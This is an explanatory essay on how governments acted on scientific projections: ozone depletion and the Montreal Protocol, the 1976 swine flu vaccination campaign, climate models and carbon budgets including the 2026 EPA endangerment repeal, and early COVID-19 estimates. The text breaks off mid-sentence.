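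In a 1979 British government report, scientists called such estimates doubtful and thought the uncertainty might have grown since 1976, while the American panel thought it had shrunk. The British scientists were closer to the truth, but the American panel had given a range of 2 to 20% around its central figure in 1976, and every later estimate fell inside it.

The exact estimate of ozone loss hardly mattered for spray cans. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the academy had predicted in 1982 that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. Even a 2% loss, the lowest of the official estimates, would mean 24,000 to 60,000 more cases, which is a lot of harm to accept for one kind of deodorant can. The estimate mattered more for uses that were more expensive to replace. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed limiting those too in 1980, but the proposal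 was not adopted as the estimates fell. By the mid-1980s, world production was growing again.

### The hole that the models missed

When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, it told NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, to monitor the stratosphere for early signs of change and to report every two years. But Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey discovered the Antarctic ozone loss, through ground measurements at Halley Bay. The October average there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the early 1970s to about 200 in 1984. (A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.) An American satellite had recorded the same losses, but its software flagged readings below 180 units as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British team published.

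| Date | Step | Evidence of harm at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish the chlorine cycle | None |
| 17 March 1978 | American agencies publish the aerosol rules | None |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention | Measured in Antarctica, but not widely known |
| 16 May 1985 | Farman and his colleagues publish the ozone hole | Public |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | Public, with the cause still in dispute |

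The Vienna Convention committed its members to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The world agreed to these binding cuts only after the harm had become visible, so the aerosol ban is the better example of acting on a projection alone.

When negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nobody had yet shown that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Aircraft were flying into the hole that month to find out, and NASA announced their results two weeks after the negotiations ended. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the treaty rested on models of gradual global ozone loss and that the hole played no part in it. The hole played no formal part, but two years of alarming satellite maps probably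 had some influence on the governments that signed.

The models missed the hole because of the gap that Molina and Rowland had pointed out in 1974. Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in two compounds that don't attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. As gases they barely react with each other. But in the Antarctic winter a ring of wind, the polar vortex, traps air that becomes cold enough for clouds to form, and on the surfaces of the cloud particles the two compounds react quickly:

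HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3

The chlorine gas (Cl2) collects through the dark months. Sunlight in spring splits it into atoms, which destroy most of the ozone in the lower stratosphere within weeks. The cycle described in 1974 can't do this alone, because it needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height. Over Antarctica, two chlorine monoxide (ClO) molecules combine instead, and sunlight then releases their chlorine.

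The projection was right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but badly wrong about where and how fast. Official estimates of ozone loss had fallen to their lowest point just as the hole was opening. A government that took the decline in the estimates as a sign of safety would have been wrong.

### The world avoided

Atmospheric scientists have since simulated the "world avoided", in which there was no treaty. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues assumed that emissions of ozone-depleting gases would grow by 3% a year in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009). Their simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere collapsed in the 2050s, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that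 burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

These estimates compare the treaty with doing nothing for eighty years. Governments would surely have acted as the losses mounted, so the 67% overstates what the 1987 decision achieved. Effects over a shorter period are a better guide to the harm from delay. *Quantifying the Ozone and Ultraviolet Benefits Already Achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield and colleagues, 2015) found that without the protocol, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

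Recovery is slow because the gases have long lifetimes. The latest full assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

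A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, a change NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex. Newman said the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 level.

Industrial leaks that the treaty's negotiators underestimated are now slowing the recovery. They exempted CFCs and similar gases that factories convert into other chemicals, because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which summarises *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), the leakage is actually about 3.6%, and this use of the gases grew by 163% between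 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks would delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That date is based on a different measure of recovery than the assessment's 2040, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

In early February 1976 a 19-year-old army recruit, David Lewis, died of influenza at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Laboratory tests showed that he had a type of virus that normally infects pigs. Thirteen soldiers, including Lewis, fell seriously ill, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught the virus. The soldiers had no contact with pigs, so the virus must have spread from person to person.

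Experts feared swine flu because of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. Survivors carried antibodies against swine influenza, which suggested that the 1918 virus was a close relative. Few people under 50 had these antibodies, so most of the country would have no protection. New types of influenza virus had also caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had noted that major changes in the virus occurred about every eleven years, which made the next one due at the end of the 1970s.

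Each step in the reasoning was reasonable, but the argument relied on a handful of past pandemics, and the only evidence that this virus could spread between people came from one army base. The advice to the President included no probability of a pandemic. Two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, later interviewed the experts, whose private estimates in March 1976 had ranged from 2% to 20%.

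Vaccine makers grew influenza virus in hens' eggs, which took months, so an order in the autumn would have come too late for the winter. On 13 March David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended producing enough vaccine for the whole population and giving it to everyone. President Gerald Ford announced the plan on television on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million.

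### The campaign and its end

No outbreak followed. In July British researchers reported that the virus had made a few volunteers only mildly ill. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, and in August Congress passed a law that made the government liable for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people, a fifth of the population, in ten weeks.

In late November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome in recently vaccinated people. In this illness the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, though most patients recover. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination against swine flu. The CDC eventually counted 532 cases among recently vaccinated people, 32 of whom died. Some of the 532 would have become ill anyway. The vaccine caused a little under one extra case per 100,000 people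 vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

The trials that spring could not have revealed this harm, because only 0.05 extra cases would be expected among about 5,000 volunteers. A harm that rare becomes visible only once millions of people have had the vaccine. That is a reason to wait until the disease is spreading before giving a new vaccine to healthy people.

### Making the vaccine and using it

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, asked Neustadt and Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) they criticised the experts for overconfidence in theories built on meagre evidence, and officials for questioning the experts too little. Their most useful criticism was that Sencer's plan combined two decisions that Ford could have made separately. Ford had to decide in March 1976 whether to make the vaccine, but he could have decided later whether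 to inject it into 200 million people, since no doses would be ready for months. He approved both together.

Neustadt and Fineberg also faulted the officials for not preparing to reconsider. Nobody wrote down in March what evidence would change the plan, or set a date to review it. When the summer passed without an outbreak, no official had the job of asking whether the programme should continue, and stopping it would have meant admitting a mistake. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, requires its members to reassess the controls at least every four years. They have used those reviews to tighten the treaty repeatedly, beginning in 1990, when they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

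Sencer and his former colleague Donald Millar defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. The figures available in 1976 partly support them. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, it would have been as mild as the one in 1968, which killed about 34,000 Americans, and vaccination would have prevented half the deaths. The programme would then have saved 340 lives on average, at about $400,000 each. That is a little over $2 million in today's money, while American agencies now routinely value a life saved at more than $10 million.

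By this calculation, vaccinating everyone was better than doing nothing, but Neustadt and Fineberg's alternative was to make and stockpile the vaccine. Under the act-or-wait comparison, delaying production would have done great harm if the danger was real, while delaying vaccination would have done much less unless the disease spread faster than people could be vaccinated.

Sencer feared that air travel could spread influenza across the country before clinics could respond. Whether he was right depends on how fast the virus spread. *Transmissibility of Swine Flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (Lessler et al., 2007) estimated a reproduction number of 1.2 and a generation time of 1.9 days, so cases would have doubled about once a week. Over the ten-week campaign, a hundred infections would have grown to some 85,000, still a tiny part of the population. With a reproduction number of 2 and a generation time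 of three days, cases would double every three days, and the epidemic would be largely over before the vaccinators had finished.

Nobody had those estimates in 1976, and a summer without an outbreak was weak reassurance, since influenza usually fades in warm weather and the deadliest wave of 1918 came in the autumn. But by October the southern hemisphere had also gone through its winter without an outbreak. Ordering the vaccine in March was a good decision on the evidence of the time, but starting vaccinations in October was much harder to justify, because in seven months no one had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix.

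## Climate policy based on projections, 1979 to 2026

Carbon dioxide warms the world over decades, so governments that wanted to limit the warming have had to rely on models for much longer than they would for an influenza pandemic, which either arrives within months or doesn't. In 1992 they agreed in principle to act early, before anyone could show from the temperature record that people were changing the climate. Since then the projections have turned out largely right, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about 70%.

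### From emissions to warming

To project warming from emissions, climate modelers have to estimate how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air. Charney and colleagues, whose panel reviewed the science for the White House in 1979, reported that fossil fuels had released 78 billion tonnes of carbon since 1958, while the amount in the air had risen by 42 billion. The oceans and the remaining forests had absorbed the difference, plus an uncertain amount of carbon released by forest clearing.

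The higher concentration traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. Scientists call the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little less than the one before, so the forcing depends on the ratio of the new concentration C to the old one C0:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C0)

For a doubling this gives 3.7 watts, close to the panel's 4 watts. Climate sensitivity is the warming that a doubling would eventually cause. It is hard to calculate because warming has side effects that change the temperature further. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The more realistic models of 1979 gave 2 to 3.5°C. The panel widened that range, estimating 3°C with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. It also looked for any neglected effect that could make the warming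 negligible and found none.

With a sensitivity of 3°C, the rise from about 290 parts per million in the nineteenth century to 334 in 1979 implied

3 × ln(334 / 290) / ln 2 ≈ 0.6°C

That is the eventual warming, which the oceans delay. Scientists therefore also estimate the transient climate response, the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put it at 1.8°C.

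The panel noted that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing by 4% a year, but not until well into the twenty-second century if fuel use stayed constant. It did not try to forecast emissions, which have since grown by about 1.5% a year from fossil fuels. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity was still 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, so a government that had waited four decades for a better central estimate would have ended up with the same one.

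### Hansen's three scenarios

On 23 June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he had "99 percent confidence" that a persistent rise in global temperature was occurring, according to Discover's *Endless Summer*. *Global climate changes at forecast by Goddard Institute for Space studies* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988), published the same year, presented three projections from a single model. Scenario A assumed accelerating growth in greenhouse gases. Scenario B, which Hansen thought perhaps the most plausible, assumed slower growth. Scenario C assumed cuts so drastic that the forcing hardly changed after 2000.

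Critics later treated one of these projections as a forecast. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, quotes the climatologist Pat Michaels calling Hansen's prediction "an astounding failure". Michaels said the model had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997 and that the world had warmed by 0.11°C. But he was using Scenario A, which Hansen had described as a high extreme. Nine years is also too short to separate the effect of greenhouse gases from natural swings in temperature, especially when those years include a large volcanic eruption.

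### What governments could see in 1992

Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in May 1992, and most of their leaders signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June. Under its precautionary clause, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing" measures against them, and those measures should be cost-effective. The clause is much weaker than the nuclear safety rule, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. It rules out only one reason for delay and does not specify how much evidence is enough or how much to spend.

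When leaders met in Rio in 1992, carbon dioxide was clearly accumulating and had reached about 356 parts per million, but the evidence of harm was much thinner. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, found that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over a century. This roughly matched the models, but natural variation could also have caused it, and the IPCC thought it would take a decade or more to detect the greenhouse effect unequivocally. At the time of the Rio meeting, dust and gas from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo were cooling the world by up to half a degree. The IPCC did not conclude until 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate.

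When governments adopted the convention, they accepted a projection before the harm was visible. The convention was easy to accept because it required so little of them. Industrial countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the target was not binding.

### Testing the old projections

Early climate projections can now be compared with the climate that followed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide. They found eleven papers with 14 projections, the oldest from 1970, and added one from each of the first three IPCC reports. They compared these 17 projections with measurements from publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They tested a projection from the fourth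 IPCC report separately because ten years of data were too few to support strong conclusions.

A projected temperature can be wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because its users assumed the wrong emissions. Only the former is an error of physics. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues supplemented the ordinary comparison of temperatures with a comparison of how much warming each unit of forcing produced:

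implied transient response = 3.7 × (warming / change in forcing)

They calculated this quantity for each projection and for the real world, using five temperature records and a thousand estimates of how human forcing had actually changed. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed values included zero.

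On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Four projected too much warming, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B, and three projected too little, including his Scenario C. When the comparison allowed for forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent. Scenario C now showed too much warming, because the method works badly for a scenario in which forcing stops growing. A 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider failed both tests because its model had an unusually low climate sensitivity.

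Scenario B shows what the correction does. It gave about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing had also grown 27% faster than the best estimate of the real one, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many CFCs and related gases. (The Montreal Protocol was about to restrict the CFCs.) If warming is proportional to forcing, the model would still have been too warm with the right gases, by

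1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

or about 21%. Some of that remainder arises because the models report air temperatures everywhere, while the measurements use water temperatures at sea, which rise more slowly. The climate scientist John Christy concluded that the old model was "considerably more sensitive" than the real atmosphere, according to Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*. He was right that it was too sensitive, but wrong assumptions about gases account for more than half of the error.

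The forcing test also showed that the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched observed temperatures by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. Like several models of that decade, the projection left out the delay caused by the oceans, which made it warm too much for its forcing, and it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too weak.

The count of 14 out of 17 slightly overstates the projections' accuracy, because one with a wide confidence interval passes easily. Hausfather and colleagues also calculated a skill score, in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The average was 0.69 on both tests, so the typical error was about a third of the error from assuming no warming. That is still impressive for the oldest models, because many scientists in the early 1970s believed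 the world had been cooling for decades.

In 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes applied the same two tests to projections that Exxon scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. They found that 63 to 83% were accurate, depending on the test. But some models in the latest generation have climate sensitivities above 5°C and overstate recent warming, so the IPCC gave them less weight in 2021.

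All these evaluations concern the average temperature of the Earth's surface. A good record on a smooth global average is weak evidence that climate models would predict an abrupt change in one region, such as the Antarctic ozone hole, which the ozone models failed to predict.

### A carbon budget

In 2009 several research groups found that the warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount people have emitted, regardless of when they emitted it. The relationship is nearly linear because each extra tonne in the air traps less additional heat than the last, but the oceans offset this by absorbing a smaller share of the carbon and heat as emissions mount. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

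Policymakers can therefore turn a temperature limit into a quantity of gas:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − further warming from other gases) / 0.45

Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and colleagues estimated that people had warmed the world by 1.36°C as of 2024. If other gases add another 0.15°C, the budget for staying below 2°C is

(2.00 − 1.36 − 0.15) / 0.45 ≈ 1.09 trillion tonnes

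Total emissions, including those from clearing land, are about 42 billion tonnes a year, so this would last 26 years from the start of 2025. The Global Carbon Project, which compiles the standard yearly accounts, used a more careful method in its 2025 report and estimated nearly the same amount, 1,055 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. For 1.5°C, it estimated 170 billion tonnes, or four years of emissions, and about one of those years has passed.

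The budget is far from exact. At the ends of the IPCC's range, the same calculation gives 19 to 43 years for 2°C. Small errors matter more close to a limit. An error of 0.05°C in the estimate of warming so far changes the budget by about 110 billion tonnes, which is most of what remains for 1.5°C. Still, governments can measure emissions every year and divide a budget among countries or industries, which they can't do with a temperature limit.

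The budget can also be used to estimate the effect of delay. Each year of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.02°C, so a ten-year delay adds about 0.2°C of warming that lasts for centuries. Unlike in an epidemic, the harm from delay grows at a nearly steady rate.

The oceans' delay is in one respect less of a problem than Charney's panel feared. If carbon dioxide stayed at today's concentration, the oceans would keep warming for a long time. But if people stopped emitting it, the oceans would lower the concentration by absorbing it, and models suggest that this would roughly cancel the warming still to come. Most of the remaining inertia comes from power stations, vehicles and buildings that will burn fuel for decades unless their owners replace them early.

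### Tipping points and slow recovery

A tipping point is a level beyond which part of the climate shifts to a different state, mostly under its own feedbacks, and may not return when the original cause goes away. The Greenland ice sheet may have one, because melting lowers its surface into warmer air, which melts it faster.

Another candidate is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt, which makes the water lighter and slows the sinking. The slower circulation then carries less salt north. A collapse would cool north-western Europe by several degrees and shift the tropical rains.

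Setting an emissions budget to avoid a tipping point requires knowing where the tipping point is. One well-known estimate of the threshold for the polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The atmospheric concentration passed 350 in the late 1980s and is now about 425.

Researchers have looked for a warning that doesn't require knowing the location. Near a tipping point, the forces that return a system to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down. Suppose that a fraction a of each year's deviation survives into the next year, and that random shocks keep arriving. The deviations then have a variance of

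variance of the shocks / (1 − a²)

At a = 0.5 this variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks, at 0.9 about 5 times, and at 0.99 about 50 times. The correlation between successive years equals a, so they also resemble each other more as a rises. Fermi's pile slowed down in the same way near its threshold, but he could add one layer at a time and repeat the measurement, while climate scientists have a single record that they cannot rerun.

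False alarms are common because other changes can produce the same signs. If shocks become larger or longer-lasting, both variance and correlation rise even though the system is no closer to tipping. Changes in measurement methods can have the same effect. A system can also tip without warning if one large shock pushes it over while it still seems stable.

The Atlantic circulation has become the main test of the method. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, so Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen used sea temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. In 2023 they reported that variance and correlation had both risen. They extrapolated the trend and projected a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

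Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues objected in 2024 that the old temperature records are too sparse, and the link between temperature and circulation too uncertain, to support any date. When they repeated the calculation with other data sets and other proxies for the circulation, the projected date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

Simulations of the circulation itself have not established whether it will collapse. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 models under extreme warming or meltwater. The circulation weakened in all of them but never collapsed completely, because winds in the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued past 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation shut down in most of the high-emissions simulations.

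Ben-Yami's objection is persuasive against 2057 or any other predicted date, but it isn't reassuring, because a method that can't date a collapse can't rule one out either. The loss would be so large that preventing it could justify considerable expense, even if its probability is small and its date is unknown.

### Cooperation when nobody knows the threshold

Members of a group may not cooperate to stay clear of a threshold, even if the group as a whole would gain by it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost €15. Before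 buying, the students announced non-binding pledges.

The experiment varied how precisely the players knew the threshold, with ten groups for each range. The average was 150 chips every time.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
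| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss when the range was 145 to 155. When the range was only ten chips wider, at 140 to 160, every group was certain to lose.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted this break from a simple calculation. Suppose that the other nine players buy enough for the group to reach the top of the range if the tenth does as well. By buying one expensive chip fewer, the tenth saves €1 and gives up €0.05, a net gain of €0.95. If the range is R chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of the loss by 1/R, which costs that player 15/R on average. Buying the chip is worthwhile only if

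15 / R > 0.95

so R must be below about 15.8. The range from 145 to 155 meets this condition, and the range from 140 to 160 does not. In a wide range, a single chip is unlikely to be the one that matters, and each player is tempted to leave it to the others.

Countries negotiate repeatedly, though, and might learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, modelled this with a ten-round game for groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common fund. If the fund fell short of the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed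 the range.

With a threshold of $120, 90% of the groups that knew it from the start would have been safe, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 raised the share to only 40%. A narrower warning, of between $108 and $132, raised it to 70%, but with ten groups in each condition the improvement over 30% could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower warning paid the $132, or $22 per player, that guaranteed safety.

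Students playing for small sums are a rough stand-in for governments, but the real uncertainty is also far wider than the ranges under which the students failed. Scott Barrett told Climate Central that scientists will never reduce it to near zero. He and Dannenberg recommend making it costly for a country to stay out of an agreement, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with non-members. A carbon budget shows everyone how much is left, but each country still bears the full cost of its own cuts and receives only a share of the benefit, so it is still tempted to leave the cuts to others.

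### Emissions since 1992

The policies that followed the convention fit this explanation fairly well. Industrial countries' combined emissions fell below the 1990 level by 2000, largely because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrial countries, but the United States never ratified it, and it required no cuts from China or India. Nearly every country takes part in the Paris Agreement of 2015, and each chooses its own target. The agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

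Global fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose from about 22.5 billion tonnes in 1992 to 38 billion in 2025. More than half of all fossil carbon dioxide emissions in history have occurred since the signing in Rio. The European Union's emissions are more than a third below their 1990 level, while China's have more than quadrupled since 1992.

Emissions might have risen further without these policies. Emissions growth has slowed over the past decade as solar power, wind power and batteries have become cheap, partly because of subsidies. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, whereas comparable estimates before the Paris Agreement were above 3°C. Even so, accurate projections were not enough to produce the cuts that governments themselves had said were necessary.

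### The American dispute over the endangerment finding

US climate regulation has depended on an official judgement about the projections. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding became the basis for limits on emissions from vehicles and later from power plants. The agency announced in March 2025 that it planned to repeal the finding and published a proposal that August, according to the National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026).

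The proposal drew on a draft report by five researchers recruited by the Department of Energy: Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They argued that many models exaggerate warming, that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term trend in the United States, and that American emission cuts would affect the climate too little to detect. In a reply of over 400 pages, more than 85 scientists accused the group of selecting and misrepresenting evidence. The National Academies concluded in September 2025 that the evidence behind the 2009 finding had become stronger.

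The five were right that some models project too much warming, and most models also overestimate the warming of the upper air over the tropics. But Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic bias in past projections of surface temperature, and the case for endangerment doesn't depend on the models that project the most warming. At 0.27°C per trillion tonnes, the low end of the IPCC's range, another century of emissions at today's rate would still add more than 1.1°C to the warming so far.

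The EPA's final rule of 12 February 2026 rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles on legal rather than scientific grounds. *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards* (Nashashibi, 2026) explains that the agency decided the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. The EPA also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* (Jackson Walker, 2026) interprets this as a deliberate strategy of arguing about the statute instead of climate models.

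Some 20 states, along with cities and environmental groups, challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court in Washington. By mid-August the court had not scheduled arguments on the merits, according to a post on Watts Up With That?, a website sceptical of climate policy. *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September the EPA also repealed its 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to drop all remaining ones, which led to further lawsuits.

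The EPA does rely on a projection for one argument in the vehicle rule, that regulating vehicle emissions is futile because it would hardly affect the climate. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a motion in which the challengers complain that the agency dropped the five researchers' report, after a court found that the group had violated transparency laws, and substituted a new analysis with undisclosed methods. Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, defends the five as leading experts and considers the complaint trivial. In a version of his post on Watts Up With That?, he puts the harm at stake at 0.007°C of warming and 0.7 cm of sea-level rise, too little to measure.

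Nobody can observe avoided warming, so anyone who relies on a figure like 0.007°C is trusting a climate model. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, that figure corresponds to about 16 billion tonnes, or between four and five months of the world's emissions. At $51 a tonne, the damage estimate that the federal government used in 2021, those emissions would do about $800 billion of harm, spread across the world and over many years. The small size of the temperature change doesn't settle whether preventing that harm is worth the cost of cleaner vehicles. Almost any single measure in any country would have a small effect on its own, as would a single poker chip in Barrett and Dannenberg's game.

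## COVID-19 models and government decisions, January to March 2020

An epidemic leaves governments far less time than climate change does. If infections double every three days, waiting ten days multiplies them by about ten. By early February 2020, when most countries still had few COVID-19 cases or none, researchers had published most of the numbers a government needed to project the epidemic. A few governments acted then, but most, including Britain's, did not.

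### What researchers knew by February

By 17 January, Chinese officials had confirmed 41 cases in the city of Wuhan. That day a group at Imperial College London estimated the true number at about 1,700. The group worked it out from three infected travellers whom doctors had found in Thailand and Japan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people, and the group assumed that an infection would take ten days to come to light. The chance that any one case would turn up abroad was therefore

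10 × 3,300 / 19,000,000 ≈ 0.00174

so three cases abroad implied 3 / 0.00174, or about 1,700, in all. With only three travellers to go on, the 95% range was roughly 400 to 4,500. Even the bottom of that range was ten times the official count.

Twelve days later, Chinese researchers published an analysis of the first 425 confirmed patients. They estimated a reproduction number of 2.2 and an interval of about 7.5 days between the start of symptoms in one person and in the people that person infected. The reproduction number could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9, a wide range for planning, but every value in it meant the epidemic was growing. The corresponding doubling time was anywhere from 4 to 15 days.

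On 10 February, the Imperial group estimated that about 1% of infected people would die, with a range of 0.5 to 4%. Dividing deaths by confirmed cases gave about 2%, but this was a poor guide because officials were missing mild infections, which made the ratio too high, and some confirmed patients would die later, which made it too low.

These figures were enough to make a rough projection for Britain. A virus this contagious would infect about 80% of the population if nobody did anything, and if 1% of those infected died, the toll would be 65 million × 0.8 × 0.01, or 520,000 deaths. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chaired Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, found in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that all four governments of the United Kingdom knew that up to 80% of people might catch the virus in a reasonable worst case, and she called February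 2020 "a lost month".

At first, governments could reasonably hope that isolating travellers and their contacts would stop the virus, as it had stopped SARS, a related disease, in 2003. By the end of February, outbreaks were growing in Italy, Iran and South Korea, and there was much less reason for that hope.

| Date | Confirmed cases worldwide | Confirmed cases in the UK | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
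| 17 January | 45 | 0 | Estimate of 1,700 cases in Wuhan |
| 30 January | 7,800 | 0 | Reproduction number of about 2.2 |
| 10 February | 40,600 | 8 | Fatality rate of about 1% |
| 29 February | 85,400 | 23 | Large outbreaks outside China |
| 12 March | 125,000 | 590 | Britain stops testing mild cases |
| 16 March | 165,000 | 1,543 | Imperial's Report 9 |
| 23 March | 333,000 | 6,650 | Britain announces a lockdown |

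The world total of confirmed COVID-19 cases was misleadingly reassuring in February 2020. It only doubled between the 10th and the 29th because China had locked down Wuhan and its epidemic was shrinking. Outside China, confirmed cases rose from 319 to about 6,000 over the same 19 days, doubling every four and a half days.

### Why case counts misled

Until 12 March, British officials mostly tested people who had come from places with known outbreaks, their contacts, and some hospital patients. Later genetic studies traced most of the infections that started British outbreaks to Spain, France and Italy, and hardly any to China. Many of the travellers who brought them did not qualify for a test. On 12 March the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospitals, so the case count then mainly reflected people ill enough to be in hospital. According to the BBC, the inquiry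 found that containment had already failed by that date and that the advisers didn't know how widely the virus had spread.

Deaths were harder to miss than mild cases, but they typically came about three weeks after infection. Symptoms began about five days after infection, and patients who needed a hospital usually went about five days after that. If infections double every three days, they double seven times in three weeks, so they multiply by 128 before the deaths from the earlier infections occur.

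Britain had reported ten deaths by 12 March. At a fatality rate of 0.9%, ten deaths imply about 1,100 infections three weeks earlier. The number of people infected by 12 March itself then depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

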